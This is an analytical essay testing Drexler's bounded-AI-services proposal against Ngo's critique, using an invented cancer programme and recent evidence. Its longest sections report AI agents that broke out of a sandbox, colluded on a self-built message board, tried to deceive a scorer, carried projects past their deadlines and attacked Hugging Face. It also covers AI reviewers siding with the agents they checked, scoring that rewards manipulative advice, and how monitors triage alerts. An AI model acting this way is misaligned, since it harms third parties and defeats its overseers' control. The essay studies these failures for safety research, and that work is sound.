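| Command-line computer work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

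On average the groups did 0.3% worse than the single agents, but the results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. An agent working alone had to do these things in turn and ran out of steps before it had looked deeply into any of them.

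Minecraft planning has the opposite structure. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three jobs were unnecessary, and the messages between agents used up the budget. Kim and colleagues call this overhead a "coordination tax". A group has to compress what each member knows into messages, which a single agent avoids by keeping everything it has seen in one memory.

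This supports both Drexler and Ngo, but for different kinds of work. Much of cancer research resembles the financial tasks. Separate services can read the literature on twenty proteins, or predict the toxicity of 200 compounds, with little information about one another's progress. The search for the lowest effective dose (Section 4) is more like Minecraft, since each test depends on the last result. Dividing ten tests among ten agents would work much worse than giving them all to one agent. But Drexler could assign that whole search to one service. His proposal needs boundaries between jobs, and they can be placed where little information has to pass from one job to another.

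Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining about 37% of their variation. They conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that held generally, there would be less reason to divide work as models improved.

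That threshold should be treated with caution because it is calculated from an estimated effect of adding agents that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The business tasks are also an exception, since single agents scored 62.9%, above the threshold, and the best group still did better. Some differences are also small, such as the one on fixing software, where the best group did worse than the single agents by about two attempts in 160. All six sets of tasks are short compared with a research programme, so they provide little evidence about dividing work that lasts for years.

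A group of agents can also multiply mistakes. By one measure, which estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized agents by 4.4. This doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Measured by the rate of failed tasks, groups were typically about 1.1 to 1.3 times as bad as single agents. Groups did worse on both measures, which supports Drexler's recommendation that somebody check each result before the next agent uses it.

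*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers had derived such principles from experiments without a user. After a preregistered test, it concludes that when agents serve users, the burden of proof is on designers who want several agents. A hospital committee or a funder would be a user in this sense. On performance alone the conclusion seems fair, and someone who wants several agents for safety should be prepared to accept the drawbacks.

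### Evidence for keeping the work whole

Single models can also now do longer tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. A correction in March cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not measure reliably beyond 16 hours.

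To stay within these limits, developers would have to divide a 40-hour job into forty pieces for the earliest of these models, about eight for the next and three for the last. So they have less and less need to divide work merely because a model can't manage it. But the estimates are for tasks that the model fails half the time. If nobody checked the work, three such pieces in a row would all succeed only one time in eight. The tasks are also mostly in software, where a program can test the result, and a model that can complete a 16-hour coding task may not be able to direct a laboratory for an afternoon.

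*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested frontier agents more directly by giving them whole research questions. These were the central questions of two unpublished AI papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' original authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results.

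Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. The test also didn't include a group of human researchers given the same six days. Still, the pattern fits Robin and Kosmos fairly well. AI systems could do the parts of the work that had a clear end point, and had the most trouble deciding what was worth doing and what the results meant. Drexler would leave much of that to people anyway. The test can't show whether a set of services would have done better than the agents, because nobody tried one on the same questions.

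In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* described a group of enzymes that Claude found "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery at first looked like stronger evidence for giving agents broad tasks. The enzymes sit beside a pattern of repeated DNA similar to the one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers have turned into a gene-editing tool.

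Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling, and one agent noticed the repeats. Anthropic says this would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, and said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

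Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. His group had studied the system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. If some of that research reached the agents, people had done an important part of the work. But the overlap alone doesn't prove that it reached them, since two searches for unusual enzymes in DNA data could find the same one. Records of the agents' work could show how they noticed the repeats, though not necessarily what the model had learned before they started.

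Whoever deserves the credit, this is weak evidence for undivided research. The goal was a single search focused on one kind of enzyme. The work was also highly divided, with hundreds of agents examining candidates in parallel, and it resembles the financial analysis far more than the Minecraft wall. The agents did have more freedom than the services in the invented cancer programme, because their instruction was loose and they had to judge what counted as interesting.

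### Dividing the work and dividing the power

Most of this evidence is about performance, and dividing a task can improve performance without making the system safer. In Co-Scientist, the agent that proposes a drug and the agent that criticizes it both run on Gemini 2.0, with different instructions. This division may well improve the proposals, but it doesn't limit what the system as a whole can do.

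Co-Scientist could not give anyone a drug because it had no laboratory and no patients. Oncologists chose the candidates and scientists ran the tests. Robin depended on people at the same point. In both projects, the boundary that matters for safety is between the AI system and the people who can act on its suggestions, and it would have existed even if a single agent had written all the suggestions.

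Parts of the same system can also have different permissions. Robin's data agent works in a closed software environment with only two tools, one for editing and running a notebook of code and one for submitting its answer. It can't order a drug. But the code it runs can do many things, including install new software, so a short list of tools can still allow a wide range of actions. Robin also uses models from different companies, with OpenAI's o4-mini proposing hypotheses and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judging them. This makes the two models less likely to share blind spots, although the researchers chose this setup to improve the rankings and don't present it as a safety measure.

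The controlled comparison by Kim and colleagues kept the tools the same and varied how the agents communicated, so its "coordination tax" is the loss from dividing the reasoning among agents. Nobody has made a comparable measurement of the loss from separating permissions, which could be quite different. A single agent could keep its whole memory of a project, lose nothing in hand-offs, and still have to ask a person before using a laboratory.

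An experiment could distinguish the two losses by running the same research projects in four ways, with the same model and the same amounts of computing and human time.

| | One set of permissions for the whole project | Separate permissions, with a person's approval between stages |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with a continuous memory | The agent has every tool from the start | The agent remembers everything but gets each tool only when a person approves the stage |
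| Several agents that hand over reports | The agents share every tool | Each agent has only the tools for its own task, and a person approves each hand-over |

Comparing the rows would show how much a project loses when work passes between agents, and comparing the columns would show how much it loses when people control each stage. The projects would have to include some that divide easily, such as screening compounds, and some in which a late result can overturn an early choice, such as the choice of protein. Laboratory staff would test the candidates without knowing which arrangement produced them. For questions that laboratory tests can't settle, the researchers could borrow the method of Kirgis and colleagues and have scientists who have written unpublished papers grade the answers, also without knowing where the answers came from.

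Finding out whether dividing a research goal loses the result would take far more testing than any of the published projects has done. Suppose that 30% of the candidates from one arrangement work in cells, compared with 20% from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need to test about 290 candidates from each arrangement, or nearly 1,200 for four arrangements. Co-Scientist's leukaemia study tested eight single drugs. Even the larger experiment would measure success only in cells, and a treatment that works in cells can fail in patients years later.

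## Do bounded tasks keep AI systems within bounds?

Giving services separate permissions makes them safer only if they stay within those permissions. An AI system may exceed its authorised scope, meaning the systems, resources and actions that its instructions permit. The coordinator that assigns tasks may become an open-ended planner. The services may also cause harm together even if each stays within its own limits. An unusually well-documented incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is relevant to all three failures.

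### An evaluation that reached another company

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent was given a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to OpenAI, each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could install software from an internal package store but was not supposed to reach the open internet or the other agents.

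Some of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the package store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

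The agents broke their written instructions, which allowed an attack only through the named weakness, and broke out of the sandbox meant to keep them away from everyone else's computers. They also understood that they were going too far. One wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

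The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The investigators give 26 June as the official starting date, but nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The evidence for the months before the attack, and for the following week, when agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems, comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

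### Why the agents did not stop

Many of the agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. ExploitGym had 198 such tasks out of 898, and in some of them the named weakness probably can't be used for an attack at all. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

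This exposes a gap in the argument that bounded tasks remove the motive to gather resources. An agent can't finish an impossible task the way a translation system finishes a sentence, so more access might always help. Its narrow task could then give it a reason to keep gathering resources, much like the game of chess in Minsky's example.

Suppose an agent tries only to maximize its score, and gets 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Then even a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of success is better than stopping. If the developers give it 0.1 for honestly reporting that it can't do the task, it will stop once its best remaining plan has less than a 10% chance of success. But it will also give up on a difficult task that it had a 9% chance of solving, and it will still choose a cheat that works 30% of the time over stopping. So the developers have to reward honest stopping and also check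 how the agent succeeded.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes plans to do both. The same precaution would matter in cancer research, where the right answer is often disappointing. If none of 200 compounds kills tumour cells safely, the service that tests them must be able to report this without being penalised.

The agents in July misunderstood what the test required. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking anything. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to think that a scorer would check whether they had used the named weakness, so they looked for ways to deceive that scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face,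 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or get access to it. AI systems did this classification, and the investigators had little time to check it.

Training had encouraged this sort of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The limits described in Section 3 would have penalised the agent for taking over the computer instead of rewarding it.

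Deadlines also worked less well than Drexler's argument suggests. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, and many ran for several days. Agents that could reason longer were more likely to join the board, as one would expect from the calculation about laboratories in Section 2.

But an agent's project continued after its run ended. The agent that set up the main board, which called itself PHASEONE10841, passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Agents that were nearly out of time volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might teach the others something. One set up a script to report on the scorer after its own run had finished, and described this as altruistic. Deadlines work only if a system's goal ends with its task (Section 2), and many of these agents acted as though their goals continued.

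### Who coordinates the services

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo argued that the coordinator might still be dangerous even if every other service were safely bounded. The coordinator, which he calls an overseer, would need a broad understanding of the world to combine services for unfamiliar work. It would also need training over very long episodes, because it has to carry out complex plans and monitor their results. If it came to have a long-term goal of its own, it could use the services to pursue that goal, even though each service would still do only a small, limited job.

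Ngo guessed Drexler would answer that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. That fits the 2019 report, which also divides the running of services into bounded jobs. The two men would then disagree only about whether a divided coordinator could compete with a unified one. Robin worked better once its builders replaced the coordinating agent with a fixed script, which supports Drexler for work that follows the same order every time. Ngo was more concerned with new kinds of work, for which nobody has written a script.

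A coordinator can also get around limits on individual tasks by repeating them. In the invented cancer programme, the service that proposes molecules may use up to 20,000 processor-hours per call. A coordinator could use a million by calling it fifty times, without any single call exceeding the limit. It could also get around a 30-day limit by starting a new job whenever the last one ended. The programme therefore needs limits on total computing and running time as well as on each task, and the coordinator must not be able to raise those total limits.

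In the July incident, the agents coordinated in a way nobody had designed. The newcomer that inherited PHASEONE10841's notes began to organize the others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. The newcomer also appointed recruiters to find agents willing to take part in the risky experiments. This is some evidence for Ngo's view, since the newcomer had an unusually large budget and a plan that covered many other agents' tasks.

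However, it never controlled the whole group, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided coordination among themselves, with owners for particular projects and conventions for holding or vetoing an action. So coordination can be divided, as Drexler would argue, but here dividing it did not keep the agents within bounds. The attack declined after many agents stopped running early on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysts had identified as its most important coordinators. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know why they stopped. Later agents found the board again and took up its methods.

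Drexler's version would need people who decide whether each project continues, which the board lacked. The agents treated one another's messages as a substitute for such decisions. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for it. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization. In a cancer programme, a laboratory service would need a way to tell the safety committee's approval from another service's message. The July agents eventually began to sign their messages cryptographically, but a signature could prove only which agent had sent a message, and no agent had the authority to approve an attack.

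### Is collusion fragile?

Drexler answered the objection that AI systems set to check one another might collude instead, saying that collusion "can readily be avoided". He listed conditions that make it harder, and the July agents met only one of them.

| Condition that makes collusion harder | Was it met in July? |
|---|---|
| There are many participants | Yes. About 1,200 agents used the board |
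| The plot fails unless everyone joins | No. Some agents refused and the attack continued |
| Participants have different histories and opposing aims | No. About 95% ran on one model, and the leading projects all aimed to fool the same scorer |
| Each makes a single decision, which the others mostly can't observe | No. Agents worked for days and read one another's messages |
| They share little knowledge of their situation | No. The board gave them a common record |

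Having many agents helps only if the other conditions also hold. Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of exposing a plot, that one exposure is enough to stop it, and that the agents decide independently. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But if all 700 are copies of one model and make the same decision, the chance is 99%, the same as for a single agent. The July agents were somewhere between these extremes, since a few refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and left, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But leaving the group does not expose what it is doing, and OpenAI had not assigned these agents to criticize or report on the others.

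So the incident doesn't refute Drexler's claim that collusion is fragile among diverse systems with separate roles and no shared memory, but it does count against the word "readily". Drexler's argument concerns systems that answer questions, and it assumes that people can control what information reaches them. OpenAI had tried to control that information and intended the agents to work separately, but the agents built a shared memory themselves. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

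AI agents also may not betray one another for their own benefit. Human conspiracies often fail because someone chooses to save himself or leave the work to others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding among the agents. Agents sometimes pressed one another to make sacrifices. One told another to go ahead with an experiment if it accepted "permadeath", the permanent loss of its chance to finish its task, and the second agent went ahead. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when it gave them a tool for doing so, and suspects that this training led them to cooperate without the tool as well.

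The investigation also shows why a critic should not be a copy of the system it judges. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have made the change sound too serious, because the other agents on the board had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that either reviewer was lying, but could not rule it out. The critics in Drexler's proposal would need to be different models with different training, and people would have to check some of their judgements.

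### When harmless parts add up

Steps that look harmless separately can combine into something harmful, so a reviewer who sees only one step at a time can approve all of them. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can combine small security weaknesses and permissions into an attack that nobody would notice by examining each one alone. Armstrong and Levinstein made the same point in theory with two AIs that each controlled half of a laser's aim.

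The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file that it could not reach and left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had given all the agents the same password for the store, so at first they could exchange notes without breaking into anything. Although a single note like this would cause little concern, other agents learned from the notes that they could communicate, and within two weeks agents were using information from the board to reach the internet.

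People missed the combination too. Each group had a reasonable view of its own part, but nobody with the power to stop the tests had put the parts together. An internal team at OpenAI saw activity on the board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. The leaders who handled another security problem on 5 July did not realize how important the board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

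Drexler recognised this danger. By Ngo's account, he wanted safety researchers to study which combinations of services and tasks lead to risky behaviour. In his report, he also calls for more work on preventing a collection of services from acting like an agent. But two of his recommendations are in tension, because each service should know little about the others' work to prevent collusion, while somebody has to know about all of it to notice when harmless jobs are adding up to a harmful one.

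One solution is to give that knowledge to a monitor that can only raise an alarm. Drexler considers it possible for a system to have broad knowledge and no power to act. In the cancer programme, the monitor might detect that three services had each requested a few of the last samples of a rare tumour, and that filling all three requests would use up the samples. Its alarm would have to reach a person who can stop the work.

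### Limits in words and limits in practice

It is only partly true that OpenAI merely told its agents what not to do, and that proper enforcement would have prevented the attack. The table compares the limits and monitoring that Drexler recommends with those in the July test.

| Limit | What OpenAI had in place | What was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Instructions to use only the named weakness | The scorer checked the flag and ignored how the agent got it |
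| Scope of action | A sandbox with restricted access to the internet and to other agents | Agents found previously unknown flaws in the package store |
| Time and computing | A budget for each agent | Some budgets allowed days of work, and agents passed projects on |
| Side effects | Nothing in the score | An agent lost no marks for damage to other people's systems |
| Monitoring | Security alerts on the network | The monitors that read chains of thought were not running on this test |

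Only the rule about the named weakness had no enforcement beyond the instruction itself. The sandbox was a technical barrier that OpenAI had tested beforehand, and the agents still got out. The incident is therefore evidence against relying on a narrow instruction and one barrier. It is much weaker evidence against Drexler's full proposal, which also includes short deadlines, a charge for resources, penalties for side effects and independent monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate by running the monitors on the incident afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

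Drexler's defenders can't fully explain the break-in by what was missing, however. He argued that a narrow purpose itself gives a system little reason to seek more access, but these agents had a very narrow purpose and broke into another company to serve it. That part of his argument needs a further condition, that the system can finish its task or stop without penalty.

Instructions did have some effect. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, but OpenAI does not separate the two effects. The agents in July also followed a few rules that nobody was enforcing. When one suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

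A hundredfold improvement may still be too little when there are many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July. Suppose these protections reduced the share of agents that would attack the infrastructure from one in 20 to one in 2,000. Among 20,000 agents, about ten would still attack, and if they could post what they learned on a message board, one agent's success might be enough for the others to succeed too.

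OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. Three controls that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same flaw causes every failure. In July, the package store was a shared point of failure because the agents used it to reach both one another and the internet.

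In ExploitGym, models are told to break into software with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they probably behave worse there than they would if asked to rank compounds. But the incident weakens one reassurance in the invented cancer programme, that the laboratory service can't buy anything because it has no purchasing account. OpenAI had not given its agents Hugging Face accounts either, but they used login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally left exposed on the internet. A laboratory would be safer if its suppliers confirmed every order with a named member of staff and its bank refused payments above a fixed amount, since neither check would run on a computer that the service could reach.

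## Will people keep strategic decisions and control who may use planners?

A laboratory service that can't order anything will still carry out the plan it receives, so somebody has to choose a good plan. In Drexler's model, AI systems draft long-range plans and people choose among them. This could go wrong if people stop choosing because AI chooses better or faster, or if people with bad aims use the systems that draft the plans.

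### Fast decisions and slow ones

Drexler accepts that people will hand many decisions to machines. A missile defence system that waited for an officer to approve each shot would fire too late, and a trading firm that checked every trade by hand would lose money to firms that didn't. He calls these decisions tactical and expects competition to favour direct AI control of them.

He expects strategic decisions to stay with people because the stakes are higher, there is less hurry, and it is often unclear what would count as success. An AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options, so a leader can benefit from its intelligence and still make the choice.

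People can also take their time over a strategy and still have it carried out quickly. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. In a cancer programme, the board could decide in advance that a trial must stop if three patients develop liver failure. A monitoring service could then stop the trial as soon as the third case was reported, without waiting for anyone's approval.

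That works only for problems the board has foreseen. For surprises, Drexler suggests that a leader could scan a list of good options and make "a quick, gut choice", or could approve in advance a strategy that allows great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. Both leave the leader little to decide. A board that tells a service to do whatever seems best in an emergency puts the service in charge during that time. Drexler thinks surprises on this scale will be rare, particularly when leaders have superb advice. This is plausible for cancer research but less so for war, where the enemy may have equally good advice on how to surprise them.

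Leaders also have personal reasons to keep control. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that top decision makers "would not want to give up their power". He writes in his report that handing over decisions at higher and higher levels brings growing risks for shrinking benefits.

### Choosing from a list

The talk deliberately used a hard case, AI that helps a country project military power. Fast systems would handle the tactics. A commander would tell the planning system roughly what trade-off she would accept between damage to opposing forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. The system would return several good plans that balanced the three differently, and she would pick one, so the system would not have to guess what she wanted.

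A planner can draw up such a list without knowing exactly how the commander weighs one measure against another. Drexler suggests the Pareto criterion, which drops a plan if another plan is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here are four invented cancer programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Years of life gained | Trial patients seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | 40,000 | 20 |
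| B | $20 million | 55,000 | 90 |
| C | $12 million | 30,000 | 15 |
| D | $20 million | 38,000 | 25 |

The planner can drop D because A costs the same, gains more years of life and harms fewer patients. It can't rank the other three until somebody decides how many years would justify harming one more patient, and that decision belongs to the board.

A real planner would consider far more than four programmes. If it scored 1,000 of them on three unrelated measures, about 29 would pass the Pareto test on average. More would pass if the measures conflicted, as cost and benefit usually do. No board will read 29 ten-year programmes, so the planner has to pick a few to present, and the Pareto criterion can't rank the ones that pass. The planner could steer the board without making a false statement by leaving out a good alternative. The board could protect itself by asking a different system to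 look for omitted options.

### Rewarding honest advice

Whether a planner has a reason to steer the people it advises depends on how its developers score it. As an example with invented figures, suppose a service advises a hospital board on which treatments to fund. Advice that the board rejects is worth nothing. Honest advice produces a result worth 100 if the board follows it, which happens half the time. Exaggerated advice is followed 90% of the time, but the result is worth only 80 because the board expects too much of a treatment and overspends on it.

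| Advice | Value if the board follows it | Chance that the board follows it | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Exaggerated | 80 | 90% | 72 |

If the developers score the service on results, exaggeration wins by 72 to 50. If they score it on the value of the advice when the board follows it, honesty wins by 100 to 80. Writing V for that value and P for the chance that the board follows the advice, the two scores are

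score on results = P × V

score if followed = V

Persuasion raises P, the probability that the client follows the advice, but not V, the value of the results if they do. In the example, exaggeration multiplies P by 1.8 and V by 0.8, so it raises the expected value, P × V, by 44%. Drexler therefore recommends optimizing advice for the results it would have if the client followed it. The service then gains nothing by distorting the costs, benefits and risks.

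Developers would have to measure V carefully, though, because they see how advice turns out only when somebody follows it. Suppose the advice is worth 140 to hospitals with easy cases and 60 to an equal number of hospitals with hard ones, so the average is 100. If the service words its advice to discourage hospitals with hard cases from following it, the average among those that do follow it rises to 140, although the advice is no better. A score based on that average would reward a different kind of manipulation. Developers could prevent this by choosing at random which hospitals follow the advice, as researchers do in medical trials.

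Honest advice can still be harmful, as with the plan for curing Parkinson's disease (Section 1). Drexler acknowledges that avoiding such plans depends on having good options and assessing them well.

Drexler also warns that competition can restore the incentive to manipulate. Suppose two companies charge a fee each time a client follows their advice. For every hundred recommendations, the honest company collects 50 fees and the one that exaggerates collects 90, even though its clients get worse results. He compares this to news, where the stories that attract the most attention are often false. He expects the main danger to come from people who use AI to deceive on a huge scale for profit and power, and thinks any effective defence will need AI systems that can also influence large audiences.

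A cancer foundation has better defences than most customers. It can pay its adviser a flat fee, record the adviser's forecasts, and compare them with what happened. But its planner may be a general model whose developer trained it to please millions of other users, and a flat fee would not undo that training.

### The redundant executive

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo writes that if a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's way of carrying it out, "there's no reason to have that CEO any more", and the company would be more efficient without her. Ngo expects that the company's narrow AI systems would then combine into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value.

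Suppose the executive receives 100 recommendations a year and overrules ten. Three of those ten recommendations were mistakes that would have cost the company $10 million each. The other seven were good, and overruling them cost the company $2 million each. Her judgement is therefore worth $16 million a year. Now suppose the AI improves, and only one of the ten recommendations she overrules is a mistake. Her judgement then costs the company $8 million a year, and the shareholders have a financial case for removing her.

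These figures could be misleading. If one recommendation in twenty years would have ruined the company, her veto might be worth far more than it costs, but ten years of ordinary results probably wouldn't show that. A company whose competitors had already dropped such vetoes might not wait for better evidence.

Drexler's argument that leaders hold on to power doesn't fully answer Ngo, because a chief executive doesn't decide whether she keeps her job. Drexler allows for leaders who have "lost the trust of other, more powerful human decision makers", and shareholders could lose trust in an executive for the reason Ngo gives. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

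Ngo's argument is strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as a better decision, as when shareholders compare profits. But when a cancer charity's board chooses between two programmes, it is deciding how much harm to patients is acceptable. An AI system could predict the effects of both programmes perfectly without proving the board's choice wrong. Ngo's reasoning therefore applies more to people who pursue a set goal than to people who decide what the goal should be.

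Even so, the board could become redundant by approving the first option every time. The charity could test for this by occasionally adding a plan with a serious, known flaw to the list and checking whether the board notices. If the board often missed such flaws, its approval would provide little protection, whatever its formal powers.

### Who directs research at AI companies

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of this, because their employees use very capable systems all day and competitors would overtake them if they wasted time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0,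 where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop.

At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

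A person still gives Claude the task at the "leads" level, although the word suggests that Claude chooses what to research. Only at AL5 would the system identify a problem and decide what work to do, and Anthropic says that Claude hasn't reached AL5 in any area the company measured. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months shows how quickly people are handing over the work, but it is much weaker evidence about who sets the strategy.

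The figure is also hard to check. Anthropic based it on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and interviews with employees, also suggests that people still do the most important parts of AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic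 acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, the company's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, though the assessment found signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models tried tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of general capabilities. This is one organization's judgement, but if the best models don't yet match its ordinary staff, they probably can't replace most chief executives either.

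There is already pressure to involve people less, however. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study of Anthropic's workplace which found that AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law (Section 4), removing the waits would make the sessions up to five times as fast. The company would gain less than this, because a user can work with one agent while another waits. But human attention has become scarce. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who faces "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

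The same study supports Drexler's expectation that people will do more of the directing. The share of interactive AI sessions used to set up, direct and supervise AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hiring managers now value autonomy and judgement over specific technical expertise.

### Directing and watching

Drexler argues that people can stop doing research themselves without losing control of it. He separates human involvement into participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means doing part of the work, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for danger so that somebody can step in. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the cycle in which one technical improvement leads to the next, so they need not delay it.

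At Anthropic, people still seem to provide most of the guidance, while AI has taken over much of the monitoring. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People received about 50 of those transcripts a week.

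No group of people could read everything that 30,000 agents do, so some automation is unavoidable. But people at Anthropic can step in only if the automated systems send them the right 50 transcripts. The cancer board faced the same difficulty with its list of programmes, since in both cases the people in charge see only what an AI system has selected for them.

Drexler is less worried about monitoring basic AI research, because it need not affect the world directly. But research stays separate from the world only if developers enforce the separation. The attack on Hugging Face (Section 6) is a strong reason for caution, because it came from a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

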